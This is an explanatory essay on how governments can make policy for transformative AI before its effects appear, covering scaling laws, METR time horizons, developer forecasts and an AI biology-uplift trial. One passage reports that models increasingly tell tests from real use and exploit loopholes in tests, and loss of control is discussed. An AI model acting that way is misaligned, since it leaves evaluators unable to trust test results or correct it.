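# Making policy for transformative AI before its effects can be observed

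## What does it mean to make policy for effects that cannot yet be observed?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody has yet seen AI do this. Some AI companies nevertheless expected, years in advance, that their products would reshape economies and national security. Governments had to decide how much to do based on that expectation.

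In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and others strongly suspected AI would change the whole policy landscape within a few years, as nuclear weapons had changed geopolitics. People who looked only at what AI products could do at the time saw something closer to "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". Amodei acknowledged that even willing lawmakers would have found it hard to design the right policies, because the radical effects had not arrived and nobody knew what form they would take.

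Amodei was writing in retrospect about a technology he sells, so his account of what Anthropic foresaw needs checking against documents from those years. But one need not trust him to see that lawmakers faced a blank page, because that follows from the situation.

### What a law can take hold of

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, uses the definition of transformative AI above, which identifies the technology by its consequences. An inspector therefore cannot tell that a model is transformative by examining it, just as an engineer could not have confirmed the industrial revolution by taking apart an early steam engine. Confirmation comes only after the effects occur, but a law has to refer to something that exists today.

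Frontier models, which already exist, are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that they can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a document or writing software. This year's frontier models will soon be ordinary. Training compute is easier to define. It is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model, and it is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, which makes it convenient for legislators. Amodei's proposal would require outside tests for models above a compute threshold.

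However, training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what lawmakers care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A threshold on training compute alone can miss a model that became more capable in either way.

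### Why nobody sees the effect

An effect may be unobservable because it has not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In June 2026, Amodei still placed serious risks from AI autonomy in the future, though perhaps the near future. Until the harm occurs, surveys cannot detect it, but a government can watch for the capabilities that would have to come first. It can also hire staff and secure legal powers before it needs them.

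Other effects exist, but only the developer can see them. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some leading AI companies had reported by April 2026 that current models were writing a significant majority of the code for the next ones. If this speeds up AI research, outsiders will know only what the firms and their engineers choose to tell them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. The remedy is to give outsiders access, through disclosure duties or outside testers. Access has a limit, because developers do not see everything either. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Even the company that trained a model could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

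Other effects, such as those on employment, may have already occurred, but official statistics pick them up late or cannot attribute them to a cause. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Total employment can stay flat while one group does badly, because gains in one occupation can offset losses in another. And if junior writers find less work, the figures show the drop but not its cause, which could be AI, a weak economy, or some change in publishing. To detect and explain such effects, statisticians need more detailed and more frequent data, ideally including which firms use AI and for what. Amodei notes that governments hold kinds of data that AI companies lack.

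These remedies cannot replace one another. A disclosure law can bring out a test result that a company has kept private, but it cannot reveal a danger that no model yet poses. A better labour survey cannot show what is happening inside a laboratory. Effects also move from one condition to another, as harm to computer security seems to have done. According to Amodei, this harm was a forecast until Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. But Bengio and colleagues had already found criminals and state-associated attackers using general-purpose AI in their operations, so the change was probably less sudden than he suggests.

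### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn next year, but it can estimate how many will from its records of many houses, and set a price. This is risk in the narrow sense, where someone knows the probabilities but not the outcome.

A regulator facing such a risk can calculate whether a rule is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability of a harm if the government does nothing, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *C* the cost of a rule that would prevent it entirely. The rule is worth its cost when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. For example, a $1 billion rule that would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth its cost if the harm is more than 1% likely.

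Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. For the same imaginary rule, one expert might put the probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The first would expect the rule to save $10 billion and the second $100 million, so they would give opposite advice, and there is no series of past cases to show which of them is right.

Forecasts of AI progress resemble this much more than they resemble fire insurance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes them as plausible futures to which the OECD assigns no probabilities. They range from a plateau to faster progress than today's, and the OECD found too little evidence to rule any of them out. The list of possible outcomes is also open-ended because,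 as Bengio and colleagues observe, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, thought that anyone trying to steer a new invention is normally in this position. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he wrote that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harm exists or is coming, and must still be able to change the technology. He argued that these two conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its social consequences to justify changing it, and by the time the consequences are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

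Collingridge's example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Later generations could see these effects but could do much less about them. Part of the reason is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. People also come to depend on them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

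Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would help. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) adds his advice to keep several technical options open, and explains that a system of many small units leaves more room for choice than one of a few very large units with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. The hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres that AI companies have announced resembles the second arrangement, which he warned against.

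Croy objects that choosing the most correctable path takes some of the foresight that Collingridge called impossible. Flexibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor the air, or whether the monitoring would be worth it. Croy resolves this by treating foresight as a matter of degree. He grants that nobody in 1990 could predict everything that would follow from adopting electric cars, but argues that people could forecast the consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the motor car. This seems right, and the dilemma still holds as a tendency, which is enough for making policy.

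The historical record supports the weaker reading too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators did well with pollution from novel products because the underlying chemistry was familiar. Mechanisms were harder to analyse in civil aviation and nuclear power, but regulators succeeded there because operators could build precaution into the equipment and the training, and because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems. General-purpose AI closely fits one of the categories that the article describes as hardest to control, technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

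### The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than laws and agencies can adapt. The term is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. In the introduction, Andrew Askland observes that privacy rules often address a "snapshot" of an information technology that has already changed. Winter and Bullock give an American example. Congress tried to get ahead of home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The gap may be wider with AI. Amodei says that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a single law.

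Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to gather and assess evidence about how the changes affect society. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures that then become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

People often confuse the pacing problem, the evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem. It would still face the evidence dilemma, because its members would not know what to put in the law, and Collingridge's dilemma, because factories, habits and commercial interests would become entrenched around a technology however fast the parliament voted. If an ordinary slow parliament knew from the first day exactly what a technology would do, it would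 face only the pacing problem.

Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma are more closely related, but they differ over the main risk of waiting. For Collingridge, the risk is that the technology becomes entrenched and hard to control. The evidence dilemma would apply even to a technology that stayed easy to change, because people can be harmed while researchers are still collecting data. It also places more emphasis on the damage that a bad early law can do.

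### Two ways to be wrong

A government can err by acting on a danger that never comes or by failing to act on one that does. People disagree about how much evidence it should have before it acts, and the disagreement is hard to settle because both errors do harm.

Winter and Bullock argue that over-regulation kept nuclear plants from competing on cost, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that those plants could have prevented. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, with about 4,000 more early deaths projected from cancer, while coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. But the same article credits the nuclear industry's good safety record to precaution built into equipment and routines, and some of that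 precaution presumably made the plants expensive. Even after decades of experience, people can still disagree about whether governments regulated nuclear power too much or too little.

A government that does nothing risks responding badly later, in addition to allowing the harm itself. Winter and Bullock warn that a government caught unprepared may regulate in a panic. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing also takes years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably finish too late. Acting afterwards has sometimes worked, as when countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cautions that this counts as a success only where nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Some AI decisions cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers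 that encode what it has learned, nobody can recall them.

A government can make both mistakes with a single law if it regulates the wrong thing. Amodei says this has happened with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. He gives no data for the 95% figure. A legislature would have to pass another law to fix such mistakes, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy.

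## Why did some AI developers expect large effects when their products looked like consumer software?

Using an AI product showed what AI could do at the time. Developers also looked at how quickly AI had improved as they spent more on computing power, and many assumed the improvement would continue. In June 2026, Amodei gave this as the basis of Anthropic's expectation, writing that AI's scaling laws, which have over a decade of evidence behind them, predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows.

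A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow, which is narrower than a law about general cognitive capability. To forecast effects on economies or national security from it, a developer also has to assume that lower error brings useful abilities and that those abilities change society soon after they appear. The evidence for the first assumption is weaker than the evidence for the scaling law, and the evidence for the second is weaker still.

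### How the scaling law works

A language model learns by predicting text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Researchers measure its error, called the loss, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, then averaging over many tokens. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3. No model can reach a loss of 0, because human writing is not fully predictable.

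Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with scale. They worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and Amodei was one of them. Their models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When they plotted loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line, which is the mark of a power law. For a developer who divides compute in the best way between a larger model and more data, they estimated

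L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that they fitted to the data.

If a developer multiplies compute by ten, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. The constant cancels out, so the percentage is the same for small and large starting budgets. Multiplying compute by a hundred cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

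Kaplan and colleagues said that a power law means diminishing returns, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about small exponents. Developers cared about the law anyway because it was regular. It held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, and the network's internal shape made little difference within wide limits. A company could therefore expect a better model from a larger budget without waiting for a new invention.

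A small fall in loss also compounds over a passage. If the loss falls by 11%, from 3.00 to 2.67, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises only from 5% to about 7%. But the probability it gives to a whole passage of 100 tokens rises by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

None of this was secret. Kaplan and colleagues published their paper in January 2020, and any government could have read it.

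### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that developers with ten times as much compute should make their model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this advice led to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that developers should increase model size and data equally. Ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, with about 3.2 times as much data. They modelled the loss as

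L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having too small a model, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. A developer who keeps enlarging the model while neglecting the data shrinks the second term and leaves the third almost as it was.

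Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. They had also used mostly small models. As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects.

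The correction also addressed a warning in the 2020 paper. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations would contradict each other at around 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, because their recipe added data so slowly. They expected the law to fail by that point, though they called the figure very uncertain. Gopher came close to it within about two years, using 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The recipe from Hoffmann and colleagues increases data as fast as model size, which removes the main cause of the contradiction.

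Researchers still use this general picture but trust the exact numbers less. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data and disputed the reported confidence intervals. Developers now often train a small model on more data than the 2022 recipe recommends, because a small model costs less to run. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats any scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions can produce different slopes. The episode matters for judging the developers' foresight because the people who knew the law best were right that larger budgets would keep reducing the loss, but had misjudged how to use the law.

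### From lower error to new abilities

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss translated into better performance on relevant language tasks. They suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, just as smooth overall economic growth can hide the particular technologies behind it.

A reader of the paper in 2020 could therefore estimate the loss of a model with a hundred times the compute, but could not tell whether that model would write working software, and certainly not whether software companies would then hire fewer people. Amodei's 2026 statement that scaling laws predict exponential growth in "general cognitive capabilities" goes well beyond the paper he helped to write.

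The law also contains no dates. If companies multiply their training compute by ten every two years, the loss falls by 11% every two years. If investors cut funding, it falls more slowly or stops falling. Using the law to predict a date therefore also required predicting how much money companies would raise.

Some of the rapid progress that people expected because of the 2020 scaling law came from methods the law did not cover. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years or so after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful results.

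### Extrapolating from time horizons

A time horizon is closer to what a policymaker wants to know. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, produces the best-known series. Its staff time skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimate the time where they have no usable measurement. They have each model attempt every task several times, and then fit the curve

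p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h the chance of success is one half.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. A horizon that starts at H and doubles every T days reaches H × 2^(d/T) after d days.

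Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is a good starting point for an example. METR (2026) put its time horizon at 60 minutes in a revised series in January 2026. The table shows what that horizon would be after 365 days at three different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Period with roughly this pace | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 3 h 38 min |
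| 131 days | since 2023 | 6 h 54 min |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 17 h 10 min |

METR (2026) gives a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is twelve times the starting value and corresponds to a doubling about every 102 days.

Nobody could have used all three rows in February 2025, however, because METR published the 131-day and 89-day figures only in January 2026, after fitting them to models that included those of 2025. In spring 2025, a forecaster had the seven-month trend and some evidence of a faster one. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, puts the faster trend at a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. Starting from 60 minutes, that range gives between 5 hours 17 minutes and 16 hours, which includes METR's measurement. The seven-month trend gives less than a third of the measured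 value. The faster trend would therefore have produced a better forecast, but one based on six data points would have been hard to defend to a sceptical minister.

The measurements are also imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which covers both of the faster rows. When METR excluded tasks that are publicly available online, the model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the 131-day row. In March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The trend is more robust than the individual figures. Using METR's data file with results up to April 2026, Poleg reports a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. One of the original work's main authors wrote in a January 2026 essay for METR (2026) that many people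 overstate how precise the measurements are.

A horizon of 12 hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, not that it can do a day and a half of somebody's job. For an 80% success rate, Metavert puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes. Most jobs are also messier than the tasks, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares to what a new hire or freelancer could do with little background knowledge, given clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

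It is unclear how long the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and companies can no longer scale it up so quickly. METR now warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But extrapolation can also underestimate progress. Researchers who study how well models do without writing out their reasoning used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers estimate that an OpenAI model from September 2026 probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

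### What developers saw before the public did

Developers also use their models before customers can. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Outside testers sometimes get early access too, but for less time. METR (2025) tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, before its release in November 2025. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public.

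From these cases, a lead of one to seven months seems a fair estimate, though it must vary a great deal. If horizons double every 131 days, a private model with a one-month lead has a horizon about 1.2 times that of the best public model, and one with a seven-month lead has a horizon about three times as long. The difference can be dramatic when the public model usually fails at a kind of task and the private one usually succeeds.

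Developers also get some further warning from internal experiments. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training run roughly predicts the loss after a much longer run. Hoffmann and colleagues used smaller runs to predict, before training Chinchilla, that a model of its size would make better use of Gopher's compute budget. A developer can therefore learn something about a model months before it exists. This might extend the total lead to about a year, but the experiments predict loss, which leaves the model's abilities uncertain.

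Developers extrapolated from largely public evidence when they predicted what AI would do in five or ten years. Private access can explain why a company worried in spring about something the public first saw in autumn, but not these longer-range predictions.

Most ordinary users did not use the best models already on sale, which gave them another reason to underestimate AI. About a year after the first reasoning models came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

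### What developers wrote at the time

In 2026, Amodei claimed that "we could see clearly where the exponential was going". Three well-known documents show what leading developers were willing to say in public before the effects arrived.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing and help the rival. The Charter does not say when this might happen. At the time, most people knew AI from voice assistants and translation apps, and OpenAI sold no AI product at all. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law almost two years later, in 2020, so it could have strengthened OpenAI's expectation but could not have created it. The idea of such power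 laws was not new, however, and their paper cites earlier findings, including some from 2001.

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that. He proposed taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen. At the time, the public could use GPT-3 in writing assistants and a text-based adventure game. It wrote fluent paragraphs but often made up facts. After trying it, a reader of the essay could reasonably have thought that Altman was overestimating AI.

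In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though he said it might take much longer. He suggested it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. ChatGPT's standard model at the time was GPT-4o. METR later estimated its time horizon at five to nine minutes, depending on the tasks and software used.

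The documents support part of the claim, whether or not the forecasts proved accurate. Developers openly said they expected effects on the whole economy when their products showed little sign of them. The word "clearly" is harder to defend, because the Charter has no date, Altman's timetable runs over decades, and Amodei allowed for a long delay. Amodei also concedes in his 2026 essay that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic did not know how best to test for the risks.

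### Interest, selection and hindsight

Developers had financial reasons to make large claims. A company that says it is building the most important technology in history will attract investors and staff more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who are critical of such claims, give GPT-5 in 2025 as an example. Altman said in some places that the aim was to make the product easier to use, but constant hype had led people to expect a leap in ability, and many were disappointed.

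Policy statements are harder to interpret. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including any made by Anthropic. A company that cared only about next year's sales would be unlikely to ask for this. But an established company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new one, so the request does not prove that he has no commercial motive.

Commercial interest does not explain the measurements well. Hoffmann and colleagues worked for DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI that would have gained from showing that the approach was mistaken. They found a serious error in OpenAI's recipe but confirmed that performance improves with scale. METR, which does not sell models, also found exponential growth. Its independence is limited because it relies on companies for some facts. When Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on some publicly available tasks, METR asked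 Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them, and Anthropic said it had not. Commercial interest probably did more to shape how developers talked about the trends, and which consequences they stressed, than to produce the trends.

Self-selection makes agreement among people who work at AI companies weaker evidence. Suppose one AI researcher in ten expects AI to transform the world, and only those researchers apply to a company whose mission assumes it will. Everyone at the company will then agree, whether or not they are right. Something like this surely happened at OpenAI, which announced its mission before it had much evidence to show. Agreement between companies is not independent either. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper, including Amodei and Kaplan, went on to co-found Anthropic. When OpenAI and Anthropic expressed similar expectations in later years, a government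 was partly hearing from the same small group twice. This is no reason to think the group was wrong, but a government should give more weight to the group's data than to the agreement among its members.

Hindsight makes the past look more predictable than it was. A person who suspected in 2020 that AI would become important may remember in 2026 having known it. Dated documents help correct this. The 2020 paper, for example, shows that Amodei and his co-authors treated the link from loss to abilities as an open question. But dated documents don't correct for the selection of which documents get read. People still read Altman's essay partly because AI advanced so much after he wrote it. Backers of other technologies have also charted rising trends and predicted a new economy, and when the trends flattened, few people reread their forecasts. A fair estimate of how often such forecasts succeed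 would have to include those too.

Even with these caveats, developers had good evidence by about 2022 that models would keep improving, and better evidence once the time-horizon series existed. They had much less evidence that society would change within a few years. That prediction relied on their own judgement, and it is where their interests and self-selection could have had the most influence.

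### The same trends, read as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor disputed that step in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They do not predict that AI will stop improving.

Their argument depends on the steps between an invention and its consequences. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the same work, describes four. Someone invents a new method, such as the language model, and then someone turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start to use the product and learn what it is good for. Finally, organisations, laws and working habits adapt, which usually requires many people to agree on a change. Better models speed up the first step far more than the last. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*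 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the failure to modernise is very costly. More capable software would not remove whatever is preventing that modernisation.

The low use of reasoning models fits this account. The original essay's figure for generative AI use, only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, also fits it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes that figure in a reply.

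Narayanan and Kapoor also think that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026, which they consider very accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about society. They conclude that governments should build resilience, meaning the ability to respond quickly to effects that nobody foresaw, and worry less about how fast models improve.

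They already assume rapid progress, so no graph of loss or time horizons can refute their view. They acknowledge this, and add that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them either. Fast and widespread social effects would count against their view. They plan to turn one of their research projects into an early-warning system that shows when AI agents become capable enough to have such effects, and they accept that agents this capable would make their theory much harder to defend.

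*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects are not enough to conclude that AI is like past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. This objection is fair, because early adoption would be slow whether or not AI is like past technologies.

The argument that slow institutions will delay AI's effects is most convincing for hospitals, courts and schools, where thousands of people have to change how they work before AI makes much difference. It is less convincing where a few people can act alone. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers does not have to wait for a profession to retrain or a legislature to change the law. An AI company that uses its own models to develop better ones also avoids most of the usual delay, because it both develops and uses them.

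In reply to the point about AI companies, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving a system's technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, and that these obstacles limit both how powerful AI is built and how it is deployed. They also think people can keep advanced AI under control without a scientific breakthrough, which conflicts with Amodei's warnings about AI autonomy.

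## How accurate have the early forecasts been?

AI developers predicted that models would become much more capable and that capable models would soon change the world outside the laboratory. A government deciding how far to trust the next prediction can check the old ones that named an observable outcome and a date, but few did. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can learn how reliable they are only by seeing whether their predictions come true.

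### A warning with no date

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a coherent page of text, but declined to publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It didn't say when these misuses might occur, and OpenAI admitted it was unsure whether holding the model back was right.

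Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

OpenAI then tried a staged release, in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model and looks for misuse after each one. The smallest version came out in February, one about three times as large in May, another in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, cites the minimal evidence of misuse as one of several reasons for publishing the two largest versions.

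When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far but could not be aware of every threat. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for text from the version released in May.

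The warning's prediction about spam came true some six years later, with far better models than GPT-2. At the end of 2019, the warning would have seemed exaggerated. By April 2025, language models were writing about half of all spam, on a conservative estimate, and about 14% of the emails in which criminals pose as a business contact. Attackers seem to use the models mainly to polish their wording and produce many versions of a message.

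The prediction about disinformation has been less accurate. People have used AI to run influence campaigns, but in one that OpenAI investigated, most posts drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case with more engagement, and attributes that engagement mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted the material. OpenAI can most easily observe campaigns that used its own models, so other campaigns may have been more successful without being noticed.

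### The biology forecast

Amodei (2023) gave a more specific forecast to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the steps in a biological attack that require specialist knowledge missing from textbooks and Google. The models of the day could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, to between July 2025 and July 2026, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply all of them without appropriate guardrails.

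The best public test began just before the window opened. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had no AI. For eight weeks, five days a week, participants worked without a teacher or a written protocol on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

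Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, chance could easily have produced a gap in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made participants slightly worse or more than doubled their success. The probability of some benefit was about 85%. The AI group also got further, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. But Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they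 had registered in advance.

The trial counts against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast, in which a chatbot makes almost anyone a competent virologist by mid-2025, but it does not settle the matter. Amodei predicted that AI would supply missing knowledge, and a person can have the knowledge and still contaminate the cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and combine the separate tasks into one project, which the participants did not have to do. On the other hand, an attacker might have more than eight weeks, or be better at getting good answers out of a model than the AI group, two in five of whom never showed a model a picture of their work.

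Anthropic's own measurements point to a larger effect. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. He does not describe the measurements in enough detail to show whether they covered comparable tasks. He also thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree, but not in biology, through the whole process of making a weapon. So halfway through his forecast window, he thought the danger was near but not yet present.

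Developers expressed more concern, though still with caveats, in their 2026 system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In February, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex treated the model as "High" in biology, the company's category for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In June, Anthropic concluded in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the companies' own judgements. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the forecast remains unproven at the end of the period it covered.

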